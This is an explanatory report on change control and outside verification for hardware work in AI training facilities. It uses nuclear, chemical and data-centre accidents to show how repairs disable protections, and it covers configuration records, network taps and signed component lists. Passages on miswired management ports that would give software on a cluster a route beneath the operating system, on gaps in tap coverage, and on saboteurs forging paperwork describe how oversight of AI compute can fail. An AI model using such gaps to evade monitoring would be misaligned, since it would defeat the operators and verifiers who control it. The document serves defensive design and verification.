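# Change control and verification for hardware modifications in sensitive compute facilities

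## What a hardware modification is and which protections it can affect

Change control is the set of rules an organisation follows when it alters equipment people depend on. Someone proposes the change, someone with authority accepts or refuses it, workers carry it out, and a record shows what is now in place. Verification means checking, often from outside the organisation, that the record is true. Nuclear and chemical plants practise change control because a repair or an upgrade can disable the equipment that prevents or contains an accident. In large computing facilities that train and run AI models, changes can likewise disable protections against fire and power failure, as well as theft and misuse. Regulators enforce change rules at nuclear and chemical plants, but many of the outside checks that researchers have suggested for AI facilities are still proposals.

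In this illustrative example, which doesn't come from any operator's manual, a technician replaces a failed node, which is one server in a cluster. She unlocks the cage around the racks and opens a rack door, which trips a sensor. She then shuts the node down and unplugs it. The chip designer NVIDIA lists eleven ports for a node of its DGX GB200 system: four on the network that joins the nodes to one another, four for storage and management traffic (two on each of two cards), and three for remote administration. Up to eleven cables therefore have to go back where they came from. The failed node's drives may still hold data, perhaps part of a model or the credentials the node uses to join the network. The replacement arrives with whatever version of its firmware the factory or the last repairer loaded. Firmware is the low-level software that starts and controls a component. If an outside party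 has fitted a network tap, a device that copies traffic from a link for recording or checking, the copying stops while the link is down.

### Maintenance, modification and replacement in kind

Whether this job counts as a repair or a change depends on the approved configuration, which is the recorded state of hardware, firmware and connections that someone with authority has reviewed and accepted. *Modifications to Nuclear Power Plants*, a 2022 guide from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), is based on the requirement that the design, the physical plant and the documents agree. In a cluster, this means that the drawings, the racks and the inventory must agree.

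Maintenance is work meant to keep equipment in its approved configuration or return it to that configuration. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's draft guide *Monitoring the Effectiveness of Maintenance at Nuclear Power Plants* (2018) uses a similar definition from a 1988 policy statement, in which maintenance covers the functions that preserve or restore the safety, reliability and availability of plant equipment. These include repair, preventive work, surveillance and diagnostic examination.

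A modification is a temporary or permanent change to equipment, wiring, firmware or layout that departs from the approved configuration. The IAEA counts jumper wires, lifted electrical leads and temporarily defeated interlocks (devices that block a dangerous action) as modifications, and the requirements underlying its guide apply the same controls to temporary changes as to permanent ones. By that standard, a spare cable laid across an aisle to keep a training run going over a weekend is a modification.

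Replacement in kind means swapping a part for one that meets the same approved specification. OSHA's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, the US workplace-safety regulator's rule for chemical plants, defines it as "a replacement which satisfies the design specification". The IAEA is a little stricter, since what it calls an equivalent component must either be identical to the old part or have been verified as equivalent in an earlier safety assessment.

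These definitions determine how much review a job receives. Before a change at a covered chemical plant, OSHA requires written procedures that address the technical basis for the change, its effect on safety and health, any new operating procedures, how long the change will last and who must authorise it. The employer must also train the affected workers before start-up. A replacement in kind is exempt from these requirements, but the employer must still make sure that spare parts suit their use, and must document each equipment test with the date, the tester's name and the serial number. US nuclear operators must assess and manage the added risk before they begin maintenance, even when the work does not change the design. For modifications, the IAEA recommends following the same steps every time, with a more detailed safety review for more significant changes.

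Under these definitions, replacing the failed node can be either a replacement in kind or a modification, even though the work looks much the same. If the technician installs the same model with the same firmware and connects it to the same ports, she has made a replacement in kind. She has made a modification if the new node carries newer firmware that nobody has reviewed, or if she plugs one cable into the neighbouring port, even by accident.

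An incomplete specification can let a modified node pass as an in-kind replacement. If the specification lists the processors, memory and number of ports but omits firmware versions and the make of the management controller, a node that differs only in those respects counts as in kind, and nobody examines it further. People also have reasons to stretch the category. Operators of large clusters need a wide exemption for routine replacements, because parts fail often and a full review of every swap would halt work. Anyone trying to introduce an altered part unnoticed will want it to qualify for that exemption.

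### The parts of an AI cluster

An AI cluster is a large number of computers wired together closely enough to work on one calculation. The main arithmetic happens in accelerators, chips such as GPUs (graphics processing units) that perform many operations in parallel. Each computer, or node, holds several accelerators along with ordinary processors, memory, drives and network cards. Racks hold the nodes, and switches carry data between nodes.

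In the GB200 generation of equipment, each node, or "compute tray", holds four GPUs and two ordinary processors. NVIDIA's *Data Center Architecture* describes a rack of 18 such trays with nine switch trays and a set of power shelves, so one rack contains 72 GPUs. The switch trays link the GPUs within the rack, and slower networks join racks to each other and to storage. For an older style of layout with eight GPUs to a node, NVIDIA's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture* gives 4,608 GPUs in 576 nodes, with 4,608 cables from nodes to switches and another 4,608 between switches. Those 9,216 cables serve the compute network alone, and any of them could be connected to the wrong port.

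Cisco, which sells a cluster design built around these racks, calls traffic within the cluster "east/west" and traffic between nodes and external systems "north/south." Stealing data over the network requires a north/south path, which a single misplaced cable might create.

A management controller, often called a baseboard management controller or BMC, is a small computer built into a server so that staff can administer it remotely. According to CISA (2023), the US cybersecurity agency, it runs separately from the server's operating system and allows control even when the server is shut down. The NSA, the US signals-intelligence agency, calls the firmware in these controllers highly privileged and warns that an attacker could use it to control a critical server while bypassing ordinary security tools. A rack of the GB200 design has 63 of these controllers, each with its own firmware. Each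 node has one, each of the node's two storage and management cards has another, and NVIDIA's *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD* shows one more in each switch tray. Nodes can also have other access points, such as the debugging network port and expansion card slots listed in Lenovo's guide to a comparable rack.

A power shelf in the GB200 design holds six 5.5-kilowatt supplies and delivers up to 33 kilowatts, so it has no spare supply at full load. Liquid cools the main processors, while fans cool the network and storage parts. Work on a node can therefore involve working on a coolant line a few centimetres from live electrical equipment.

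### Four groups of protections

A protection is any equipment or arrangement that prevents, detects or limits an accident, theft, intrusion or breach of a rule. Protections in a cluster fall roughly into four groups, a working classification that does not come from a standard.

Smoke detectors, leak sensors, fire suppression and backup power guard against accidents. Backup power also matters for other protections, because a fault in the electricity supply can disable cameras, electronic locks and door sensors all at once.

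Operators use locks, badge readers, encryption and network isolation (keeping a network physically or logically apart from others) to protect against theft and intrusion. The most valuable thing in the building may be a trained model's weights, the large set of numbers that make up the model, and a copy can fit on drives that one person can carry. Encryption makes a stolen drive unreadable unless the key was stolen with it.

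The next group guards against unauthorised use by people who already have a login or by AI systems running on the cluster. It includes account permissions, limits on which jobs may run, filters between networks and the means to cut a node off. Most of these depend on wiring, even though they look like software. An AI system cannot move a cable, but a technician who plugs a management port into the wrong switch could give software on the cluster a route to controllers that sit beneath the operating system. Some researchers would build such limits into the chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses accelerators that would operate only with a valid licence, and encrypted links that could cap how many accelerators work together.

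The last group of protections supports checks by outsiders. It includes tamper-evident seals, which show signs of opening, cameras, network taps and attestation, in which a device produces a signed report of its identity and the software it has loaded. O'Gara and colleagues propose that hardware could also report which accelerators and network components are connected, so that an outsider could test a developer's claims about a training run. In their paper, which grew out of a workshop in August 2024, they acknowledge that the proposals need much more work, above all on resistance to physical tampering by well-resourced attackers.

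A lock and a seal on the same rack door serve different parties. The lock keeps strangers out for the operator, who holds the key, while the seal lets an outsider see that somebody, possibly the operator, has been inside. Protections can also conflict. A door that unlocks when the fire alarm sounds lets staff escape but may also let a thief in. The IAEA addresses this kind of conflict when it asks for safety and security measures that do not compromise one another.

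### How work weakens them

Most obviously, workers can switch a protection off to do a job. They might silence the door alarm for the afternoon, or isolate a smoke detector because drilling will raise dust. Where work requires disabling a safety interlock, the IAEA recommends that the operator assess the need beforehand and have steps ready to reinstate the interlock promptly. It also recommends a check at the end that workers have removed every temporary connection and arrangement. This check matters as much as the preparation, because a detector that nobody turns back on can leave the area unprotected for months. Lapses of this kind have led to industrial accidents.

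A modification can also defeat a protection that is still running, because the changed equipment no longer supports it. NVIDIA describes its GB200 and GB300 racks as very similar, with the same numbers of compute and switch trays. But the cluster ports on the GB200 node run at 400 gigabits per second, and NVIDIA specifies 800 for the GB300. A network tap built for the slower links could not copy everything that crosses the faster ones. The upgrade would trip no alarm and break only the seals that the work required breaking, but the outside party would see less than before. Backup power sized for the old equipment could also fall short unnoticed, as could attestation if the new firmware did not produce the report that the checking software expected. These risks are a good reason to look beyond the part itself, and the IAEA asks reviewers to consider adjacent and interconnected systems, as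 well as support systems such as electrical power.

A repair also affects access control, because it brings people and parts into places from which the facility normally excludes them. A contractor inside the cage may need to connect a laptop to a management port. The failed node leaves the building with its drives, and its replacement arrives after passing through warehouses and lorries that the operator never saw. OSHA requires chemical plants to control the entrance, presence and exit of contract workers in hazardous areas, and a secure facility has at least as much reason to do so.

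The exemption for replacement in kind fits AI clusters worst where access is concerned. OSHA wrote its rule to prevent catastrophic releases of chemicals, and for that purpose a valve that meets its specification is generally as good as the valve it replaces. In a facility that expects spies or saboteurs, it also matters who handled a part, because the part can meet its specification in full and still contain something they added. A cluster operator can use the exemption to skip design review for routine swaps, but those swaps should still be subject to controls on people and parts.

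### The operator, the regulator and the verifier

Three parties have different concerns about a hardware modification. The first is the operator, the organisation that runs the facility and carries out or commissions the work. It needs to know whether the work can be done safely and whether the equipment will work afterwards. In nuclear practice, the IAEA leaves the prime responsibility for safety with the operator, even when contractors do the work.

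The regulator is a public body with legal power to inspect the operator and require corrections. It checks whether the operator followed the required process and whether the result complies with the rules. Under the IAEA's requirements for nuclear plants, whether a modification needs the regulator's approval depends on its safety significance, so the regulator examines some changes beforehand and knows of many others only through the operator's records.

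The verifier is an outside party, such as an auditor or a foreign government that has signed an agreement limiting certain kinds of AI development. It checks the operator's claims and may not trust the operator or its hardware. It asks whether the work could have hidden something, and it may have no power to order anything. The operator has legitimate secrets to keep from the verifier, so O'Gara and colleagues treat the privacy of chip owners as a design constraint alongside security.

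These positions differ widely on what counts as "independent". The IAEA recommends that, after a modification, someone from within the operating organisation independently verify that the affected systems are correctly aligned. This is a sound defence against honest mistakes, but a verifier who suspects the organisation itself would see the check as another statement from the suspected party.

The operator wants the failed node replaced and computing again by evening. A regulator would want the record that shows who classed the job as a replacement in kind, and why. A verifier would want to know whether the old node had really failed, where its drives went, whether the new node contains a network card that the old one lacked, and what data crossed the link during the hour when the tap recorded nothing.

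## How maintenance and modification have disabled protections

After a serious accident, investigators ask roughly the same questions about a repair that a verifier would ask about the failed node: what the workers changed, who agreed to it, and which protections stopped working in the meantime. Their reports on a chemical plant, an oil platform and a nuclear reactor are decades old and well studied, and a state audit of a data centre fire followed in September 2026. In most of these cases, the people who ordered the work wanted to keep equipment running, while those at the data centre wanted to make it safer.

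### A temporary pipe at Flixborough

The Nypro works at Flixborough, in the east of England, made an ingredient of nylon. In one stage of the process, cyclohexane, a flammable liquid, flowed by gravity through a row of six steel reactors, each about 35 centimetres lower than the one before. The reactors held about 145 tonnes of it at about 155 °C and 8.6 bar, more than eight times atmospheric pressure. Short pipes 70 centimetres wide connected the reactors through bellows, flexible sections that absorb small movements.

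In the spring of 1974, staff found that the fifth reactor was leaking through a crack almost two metres long. Managers decided to remove the reactor and keep running the other five, with a temporary pipe bridging the gap. The site had no pipe of the right width, so the fitters used a narrower one, 50 centimetres across. They put a sloping section in the middle because the two ends were at different heights, and rested the pipe on scaffolding.

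The bypass weakened a basic protection, the pipework's ability to hold its contents. Pressure inside a pipe with bends tends to twist it out of line, and the official Court of Inquiry put the thrust on the bellows at about 38 tonnes. The bellows were not designed for a sideways load. A relief valve set to open at 11 bar was meant to protect the system from excess pressure, but tests on replicas after the accident showed that the bellows could deform below that setting, and calculations suggested that stiff ones might tear. Even a working relief valve could therefore have opened too late to save the bypass.

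A mechanical engineer would probably have seen the problem. The post of works engineer had been vacant since January, and the works engineering department had no professionally qualified engineer. Nypro knew this was a weakness and had found a senior mechanical engineer at a related company who would advise if asked, but he did not attend the meeting where managers chose the bypass. There, only the plant engineer was uneasy about restarting before anyone knew why the reactor had cracked. Nobody calculated the loads or consulted the British Standard or the bellows manufacturer's guide, and the only drawing was in chalk on the workshop floor.

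The fitted pipe passed a leak test with nitrogen at about its working pressure, but the standard called for a test at 30 per cent above the design pressure. The bypass then ran for two months without trouble, which must have looked like further proof that it was sound. On Saturday 1 June 1974, as operators were restarting the plant after repairs elsewhere, a huge cloud of cyclohexane escaped and exploded. It killed 28 of the 72 people on site, including all 18 in the control room. An explosion on a weekday would have caught many more.

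The court heard more than 170 witnesses over 70 days but described the failure of the bypass only as "a probability". Experts for the company argued that a smaller pipe nearby had failed first and that the resulting explosion had broken the bypass. Which pipe failed first matters less for change control than for explaining the disaster, because on either account the company had put the bypass into service, full of hot flammable liquid, without anyone checking that it could bear the load.

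### Two jobs on one pump at Piper Alpha

Piper Alpha was an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, operated by Occidental. It had two pumps, A and B, for condensate, a light, very flammable liquid that separates from natural gas. Only one needed to run at a time. On 6 July 1988, pump A was out of service for two jobs. Maintenance staff were about to overhaul the pump, and contractors had removed its pressure safety valve for routine recertification. Each job had its own permit, a form that authorises the work and lists what must stay isolated while it goes on.

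The contractors could not refit the valve before the end of their shift, so they left a metal plate over the open pipe. Their permit went to the safety office, where the platform's staff kept permits for suspended jobs. The overhaul permit was in the control room, and neither permit had a reference to the other.

At about 9:45 that evening, pump B stopped and would not restart. The night shift needed a condensate pump quickly, because without one the platform could lose its main power supply. They knew that the overhaul of pump A had barely begun, so it seemed available. Nobody had told them at the shift handover that its safety valve was missing, and the valve's place in the pipework could not be seen from the pump. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, concluded that they pressurised pump A and that condensate escaped around the plate, which was not tight. The first explosion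 came at about ten o'clock. The disaster killed 167 people, including two from a rescue boat.

The automatic start on the platform's fire pumps was also disabled. Occidental routinely switched the pumps to manual while divers were in the water, even when no diver was near an intake, in case the intakes pulled a diver in. The explosion and smoke then kept people from reaching the controls to start the pumps by hand.

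Occidental had good reason to know that its permit and handover procedures were weak. A worker had died on the same platform in September 1987, and earlier in 1988 the company had pleaded guilty to safety offences involving permits and handovers. Cullen found that it had not fixed the problems. His account of the leak rests on inference, because many of those directly involved died and much of the wreckage stayed on the seabed, but the evidence about how the platform handled permits came from survivors and from long-standing practice.

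### Closed valves at Three Mile Island

Nuclear plants use feedwater to carry heat away from the reactor, and an emergency supply takes over if the main one fails. On 26 March 1979, staff at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania tested the emergency pumps, which involved closing a valve in each of the two emergency lines. Most likely nobody reopened the valves after the test, although investigators could not rule out that someone had closed them again later. The plant's licence did not allow it to run with both lines shut.

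At four in the morning on 28 March, the main feedwater pumps stopped. Workers had spent hours trying to clear a blockage in the water purification equipment, and this work probably triggered the failure. The emergency pumps started as intended, but two closed valves blocked the water. Lights on the control panel showed the position of both valves. A yellow maintenance tag covered one light, and John Kemeny's presidential commission on the accident never learned why the operators had missed the other. After eight minutes, an operator noticed that the valves were closed and opened them.

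The Kemeny Commission concluded that eight minutes without emergency feedwater had no significant effect on the outcome, although accounts of the accident often give these valves a large role. The damage came from a relief valve on top of the reactor system, which opened correctly within seconds of the shutdown but then stuck open for more than two hours while coolant poured out. Its indicator light went off when the control system sent the signal to close, whether or not the valve had closed. The operators believed that the system held too much water, when it held too little, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the reactor core melted.

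The closed valves added to the confusion in the control room because the operators had to deal with a second fault before they had understood the first. The commission thought this distraction was the valves' main contribution to the accident. The valves are still a clear case of a protection left off after a test, even though the test was meant to show that the protection worked. If the main feedwater had failed on a night when nobody looked at the panel for an hour, the same two valves might have mattered a great deal.

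### Moving the batteries in Daejeon

The closest case to an AI cluster is the fire of 26 September 2025 at a South Korean government data centre in Daejeon. The National Information Resources Service, which runs the centre, was moving lithium-ion backup batteries out of a fifth-floor server room so that a battery fire would not also destroy the computers.

A former official of the service described the centre's history to South Korea's National AI Strategy Committee, a government advisory body whose plan for rebuilding public computing is *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향* (2026). The centre opened in 2005 with its batteries in a basement room, separate from the servers. After the government adopted a shared cloud system in 2012, the service put batteries in the server rooms, and in 2014 it started buying lithium-ion ones. It recognised the danger only after a battery fire at a commercial data centre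 in 2022. Moving the batteries into the server rooms had removed a protection that the 2025 work was meant to restore.

Financial News' *BAI* (2026), which reports the findings of South Korea's state auditor, the Board of Audit and Inspection, describes how the contracted work was passed between companies. The service hired two companies jointly in June 2025 for 3.04 billion won. One of them passed its whole share to the other, which subcontracted its own share to a third company. That company gave the dismantling and reinstallation of the battery racks to two firms that were not registered for electrical work. Korean law generally forbids subcontracting of this kind. The service could have noticed, since one of the two original companies sent nobody to any of ten progress meetings. In August a site manager told the service that outside workers were coming, but it did not check who employed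 them or whether they were registered. It also did not require the contractors to write a work plan for the supervising company to check. When the contractor said that the battery manufacturer was unlikely to help, the service accepted another outside firm without checking its expertise.

On the night of the fire, the workers had cut the power to only one of eight battery racks and had not properly insulated the cable ends, according to *감사원 “국정자원 화재는 총체적 인재… 무등록 업체 불법 시공”*, a Korean newspaper report on the audit (Kim Hae-sol, 2026). Insulation matters because a battery stays charged after its breaker is opened and can still drive a current through a tool or loose cable that touches two terminals. The auditors presume that the fire began with sparks between the fourth and fifth racks.

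An earlier article, Batteries News' *Police probe lithium-ion batteries, conflicting accounts in Daejeon data center fire*, reported a claim that workers had cut the power 40 minutes before the first spark. This conflicts with the audit if it refers to the whole job, but it could be true of a main breaker with seven racks still connected behind it. A "power off" entry in a work record means little unless it names the breaker and gives the result of a voltage check.

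The fire started at about 20:15. The service's manual called for staff to cut power to the server room and give the fire crews waterproof sheets, but the staff did neither. They asked the firefighters to hold back on water because they feared it would damage the systems. The power to the room went off at 23:02, and firefighters turned on the hoses at 23:13. By then, the fire was spreading from battery to battery. The service shut down everything else in the building overnight, and 709 government systems stopped. Restoring all of them took 95 days.

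Recovery was slow partly because the backups had weaknesses. For 237 systems, the service kept the original data and the backup in the same server room, so the fire could destroy both. It did not back up a government file store called G-Drive because the data were bulky and unstructured, and those data are permanently lost. Only 54 of the 709 systems had a disaster recovery system, and only seven of those recovery systems were of any use. The service had also not set target recovery times for different classes of system, so it began with the most badly damaged rooms. Of the 58 systems with the highest priority, 12 took more than three weeks to restore.

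Kim also reports that in May 2024 the service turned away fire authorities who tried to inspect the centre, on the grounds that the server rooms were a security zone. The auditors judged the refusal improper, and the uninspected rooms included the one that burned. Secrecy may also have hampered the response to the fire. Asia Business Daily's *Acting Fire Agency Chief* (2025) reports that the agency's acting head told parliament that crews had trouble getting the building's plans during the fire. An AI company with secrets in its racks has the same reason to keep inspectors out. It could instead clear a few fire inspectors in advance or escort them, which would do far less harm than leaving the rooms unchecked.

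The auditors listed 18 violations and asked for the suspension of the team leader responsible. An academic association they commissioned estimated the total damage at 351.1 billion won. The service's own estimate of 59.7 billion won covered mainly the building and equipment, while the larger figure includes lost work and the public's time. In the criminal case, police had booked five people for professional negligence by late October 2025, according to w.media's *South Korea DC fire* (2025). Jeon's *Prosecutors demand reinvestigation of ex-NIRA chief over fire that crippled government services* (2026) reports that in June 2026 prosecutors sent part of the case back to the police, asking them to reinvestigate the service's former director for obstruction of duties and to look further into the negligence counts. The audit findings do not establish criminal guilt, and the cause of the fire is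 still officially only presumed.

Since February 2026, the government has required public data centres to have fire-resistant walls between batteries and computing equipment. A survey in June 2025, before the fire, had found that 69.5 per cent of the sites running the two most important classes of public system did not keep their batteries in a separate room. The service finished moving the Daejeon batteries in January 2026, and the government intends to close the centre by 2030. Edaily's *제2의 국자원 화재, 제도적으로 막는다* (2026) describes another reform, under which only firms with a relevant record may bid for public work on lithium batteries. That reform alone would do little to prevent a repeat of the Daejeon fire, because the companies that won the contract there were not the ones working on the racks.

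### Painted marks at Arkansas Nuclear One

After the attacks of September 2001, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) required nuclear plants to prepare for very large fires and explosions. As part of this preparation, Arkansas Nuclear One marked the roof over a spent fuel pool to show where crews should cut access holes in an emergency. The plant later upgraded the roof, and the work covered the marks, though nobody was harmed.

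In 2011, during special inspections that the NRC ordered after the Fukushima disaster, people walking through the emergency procedure on site found that the marks were missing. The plant put them back. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, published excerpts from the inspection reports.

It is hard to blame the roofers, who had no reason to think that marks on an old surface were part of a plan for cooling nuclear fuel. A reviewer who asked whether the job affected any pump, pipe or cable would have answered no. Only someone who knew the emergency plan could have seen that the roof work affected it, and that person would have had little reason to read the paperwork for a roof. Without the marks, the emergency crew might still have managed, but they would have lost time or cut in the wrong place.

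The same inspections found related problems. At the Callaway plant in Missouri, engineers replaced metal cooling-water pipes with plastic ones as part of a planned change, but nobody updated the study of how badly a broken pipe could flood the room. The new pipes could release more water than the study allowed for. At Diablo Canyon in California, a fence blocked the route for an emergency hose. In a data centre, a new cable tray could similarly block a camera's view of a sealed rack, and the installer might not know which rack the camera was meant to monitor.

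### Five failures and their early signs

Comparing these cases reveals five distinct failures. This is a working list made for the comparison, and no inquiry or regulator uses it.

A change goes unassessed when nobody with the right knowledge examines it before work begins. The bypass at Flixborough is the clearest example. Another is Daejeon, where the contractors never had to produce a plan for anyone to check. An early sign is that, on the morning of the job, no one can show a drawing, a calculation or a written plan with a name on it. A vacant post is an even earlier sign. At Flixborough, Nypro had months to notice that any mechanical change would go ahead without a mechanical engineer.

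On Piper Alpha, each job was ordinary and the danger came from their overlap, so better calculations would not have helped. Coordination fails when the people on one job, or the people running the plant, do not know about another job that affects them. In a cluster, for example, a network team might update a switch while an electrical team takes one of the switch's two power feeds out of service. An operator can check for this kind of failure in advance by choosing one piece of equipment and separately asking the control room, the maintenance office and the contractor what work is open on it. If their answers differ, the next shift may act on the wrong one.

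Restoration fails when a protection stays off after the work ends. The feedwater valves at Three Mile Island are the standard example. The signs are a tag, bypass or silenced alarm that has outlasted its job, or a job record closed without a second person confirming the position of each valve or switch. Tags can also hide problems, as at Three Mile Island, where one covered the light that would have revealed the fault. The fire pumps on Piper Alpha were slightly different, because the crew had put them in manual on purpose and would have done so again the next day. A temporary state that recurs that often is in effect a new configuration that nobody has approved.

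Support equipment such as batteries, pumps and water treatment systems can hold a lot of energy, and the main equipment depends on it. Hazardous work on it is easy to underrate because it is not what the facility exists for. The accident at Three Mile Island probably began with a blocked water purifier. In Daejeon, the manufacturer's absence and the change of crew were both visible weeks ahead. Even when a task looks simple, it is worth acting on warning signs such as the people who know the equipment dropping out, or a plan that describes the equipment's function in the building but omits the danger to workers. AI clusters have a lot of support equipment, and the people who maintain it may work for a different company from those who run the computers.

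Unseen dependencies are the hardest to catch because the job itself looks harmless, as the roofing contract at Arkansas did. The early sign is that nobody has written down what the protection needs in order to work, such as a mark on a surface, a clear path or a line of sight. Without that list, a reviewer cannot tell which jobs threaten the protection. Walking through the emergency procedure after building work found the problem at Arkansas and would find many others. The backups in Daejeon also depended on the survival of the room that held the originals, but anyone who looked up the storage location could have seen that.

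The failures also occur at different points in a job. A careful review before approval can catch a missing assessment and often a hazardous task, but it can do much less about a poor handover or a forgotten valve later on. Piper Alpha had a permit for each job, and Three Mile Island had a written test procedure. An operator that responds to every accident by requiring more approval signatures may leave poor handovers and forgotten valves unaddressed.

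### What accident reports leave out

These mistakes are easier to see in hindsight. An investigator who has traced the leak to where pump A's safety valve was missing can easily connect the two permits in the files. The night shift had a stopped pump, a few minutes to act and no particular reason to look in the safety office. The chalk drawing at Flixborough also looks damning now, but workshops all over Britain were probably making pipes from chalk drawings that year, and most of those pipes held.

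Accident inquiries show how a failure can happen but provide very little evidence of how often it does. Finding out whether missing paperwork makes an accident more likely would require comparing jobs that ended badly with similar jobs that ended well, and inquiries rarely examine the second group. If half of all successful repairs also lacked a written plan, its absence would be a weak predictor of accidents, though it might still be worth fixing because a plan costs much less than an explosion. A period without accidents does not prove that a modification is safe either, since the Flixborough bypass ran for two months without an accident before it failed.

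The NRC's 2011 inspections come closer to a measurement because they covered all 65 operating US sites, whether or not anything had gone wrong there. The NRC announced that 12 sites had issues, while ProPublica found deficiencies at 60 using the same reports. The NRC said it had counted only sites that had trouble demonstrating how their emergency plans would work. It considered none of the observations a significant safety issue individually, but saw a possible industry-wide trend of failing to maintain emergency equipment. Neither count isolates faults caused by maintenance or modification, so the inspections do not show how often such work disables a protection.

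These cases are also a limited guide for a facility that expects spies because, as far as the investigators could tell, nobody in them set out to disable a protection. The contractors in Daejeon broke the law on subcontracting, apparently for money, and even they left signs that an attentive client could have noticed. A saboteur would try to leave a complete work plan, a matching permit and a valve that appears to be open. The early signs above are useful against carelessness and haste, but their absence is weak evidence that nobody has tampered with the equipment.

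## Recording the approved configuration and how often it changes

The configuration record describes the hardware installed in a rack. Technicians need it to confirm that a new node is a replacement in kind, and auditors need it to check for tampering by comparing the rack with what was recorded earlier. In a large AI cluster, the record can go out of date within hours because parts fail every day and one repair may change several entries.

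### What goes into the record

The record begins with the identity of every part that staff can replace separately, including its serial number. Although a model number is enough for a designer, who can treat two network cards of the same model as interchangeable, an investigator may need to know which of them was in the machine on a given date.

Each part that runs its own firmware also needs its own version number in the record. *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* (Gershon, Seelam and colleagues, 2024) traces some failures and slowdowns in IBM's clusters to firmware on GPU boards, network cards and the switches inside servers. A single version number for the whole server would hide a change to any of these.

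The record needs the physical position of each rack. In Blue Vela, an IBM cluster that began to come online in April 2024, the layout came within half a metre of the 50-metre limit on the length of its fast network cables. Moving a rack a short way along the row could break a link even though every part still matched its entry. The record also needs the exact port at both ends of each cable. IBM's buyers checked their orders for tens of thousands of cables against a model of the cluster. Such a model is a good first draft of the record, but it shows the intended design, which may differ from what the installers built.

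The last element is a map from each component to the protections that depend on it. The map is easier to build by taking one protection at a time, listing everything it depends on, and then sorting the list by component. At Arkansas Nuclear One, the list for the spent fuel pool would have included paint on a roof.

The configuration record also has to show which protections are missing. The building that houses Blue Vela had only about half the power and cooling that IBM wanted, so engineers bypassed the backup batteries and the main power redundancy, which raised the available power by roughly 70 per cent. They planned to restore both over nine months. Anyone who used the standard design to plan electrical work during that period would have wrongly assumed that backup power was available.

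An operator needs one list of what it has approved and another of what is now in the racks. Management controllers can report most serial numbers and firmware versions automatically, so software can keep the second list nearly up to date. The approved list should change only when someone with authority accepts a change. If the automatic inventory overwrites it, the approved list will always match what is installed, including any part an intruder has added. The automatic inventory also misses anything that cannot answer a query, such as a seal, a blanking plate or a loose cable, so someone has to inspect those in person.

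### One rack, written down

A Blue Vela rack holds four compute nodes and four power distribution units. Each node has two processors, eight GPUs, ten fast network adapters and eight drives. Including the four node chassis and the power distribution units, the rack has 120 parts with serial numbers, not counting memory modules.

Each node also has 13 network cables. Eight go to the compute network, two to storage, two to an ordinary Ethernet network and one to the management network. The rack therefore has 52 cables from its nodes alone, and each cable needs an entry that lists both ends.

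The table shows two illustrative entries for such a rack. The positions and power feeds are invented. The network tap is also invented, as IBM does not describe one. It is on a storage link because saved copies of a model travel over the storage network.

| Field | Compute node 3 | Network tap |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Serial numbers of the chassis and its 28 main parts | Serial number, public key and seal number |
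| Firmware | One version each for the management controller, GPU board, adapters and drives | Version and digital fingerprint of the approved copy |
| Position | Rack 12, third node from the bottom | Rack 12, top rear |
| Connections | 13 cables, with the port at each end | Between node 3's first storage port and the storage switch; separate cable to a recorder |
| Power | Units 1 and 3 | Unit 2 only |
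| Needs in order to work | Cooling air, with the cable openings sealed | A 400-gigabit link, unit 2, a correct clock, an unbroken seal |
| Protections that depend on it | Encryption of the node's drives | The verifier's copy of the node's traffic on this storage link |
| Whom to tell before a change | Operator's security staff | Operator's security staff and the verifier |

Suppose power unit 2 needs replacing. The tap's entry shows that the recording will stop, but an electrician could reasonably think the job affects nothing important, because node 3 draws on units 1 and 3. The map also shows that node 3 has a second storage port with no tap on it, so traffic could leave through that port without appearing in the verifier's copy. That gap existed before maintenance began, and writing the entry exposes it.

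### Rules for keeping the record current

Two sets of American rules cover much of this subject, though neither was written for AI clusters. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, which federal agencies must use and private companies often adopt by choice or under contract. NIST published the current edition, Revision 5, in 2020 and has amended it since, including in August 2025.

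The catalogue's configuration-management family has separate controls for tasks that a small operator might combine. It treats the approved baseline (CM-2) and the inventory of components (CM-8) separately, much like the two lists above. Under CM-3, the organisation decides which kinds of change need control, reviews each proposal and records the decision. CM-4 requires an analysis of the change's effect on security before it is made, and CM-5 restricts who may make it, physically or over the network. CM-14 would block software or firmware that lacks an approved digital signature. NIST lets each organisation set many of the details, such as how often to review the baseline, so two operators can follow the same control with very different strictness.

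Electric utilities have firmer numbers in CIP-010, a mandatory standard from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) that covers changes to the computers that help run the high-voltage grid. Version 4 took effect in October 2022. In September 2025 the US energy regulator proposed approving a successor adapted to virtual machines, so a utility should confirm which version applies when it plans a change.

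Under version 4, the baseline for a covered system consists of its operating system or firmware, installed software, open network ports and security patches. The utility must authorise any change from that baseline. Before making the change, it must identify which security controls could be affected, and afterwards it must check that they still work. It then has 30 days to update the baseline. For the most critical systems, it must also check for unauthorised changes at least every 35 days.

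CIP-010's check on affected controls would suit an AI cluster because it requires someone to consider protections before and after each job. Its baseline is a poorer fit because it includes no serial numbers, rack positions or cables. A utility could swap an entire machine for an identical one running the same software without changing the baseline. Leaving out these details makes sense for a standard aimed mainly at network attacks, but it would be a serious omission where someone might plant an altered part.

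### Signed component records

An operator can record a server's serial numbers when it arrives, but several parties have already handled it by then. NIST's voluntary guide SP 1800-34, *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices* (2022), shows how to compare a computer with a list its manufacturer signed. The demonstrations used laptops and ordinary servers, not racks of accelerators.

At the factory, the manufacturer lists the machine's components and signs the list with a private key. It ties the list to the machine's trusted platform module (TPM), a security chip that holds a key that is very hard to copy. When the machine arrives, the customer checks the signature, confirms that the right TPM is present, and runs software that reads the components and compares them with the list. A drive swapped in a warehouse would show up as a mismatch. The customer can repeat the comparison while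 the machine is in service.

The signature proves that the list came from the manufacturer and that nobody has changed it, but not that the listed parts are harmless. Many parts identify themselves only by reporting a serial number, which a counterfeit could copy. The comparison also misses anything the computer cannot detect, such as a device clipped to a cable, and it covers one machine at a time. The rack record still has to include the machine's location and what it connects to.

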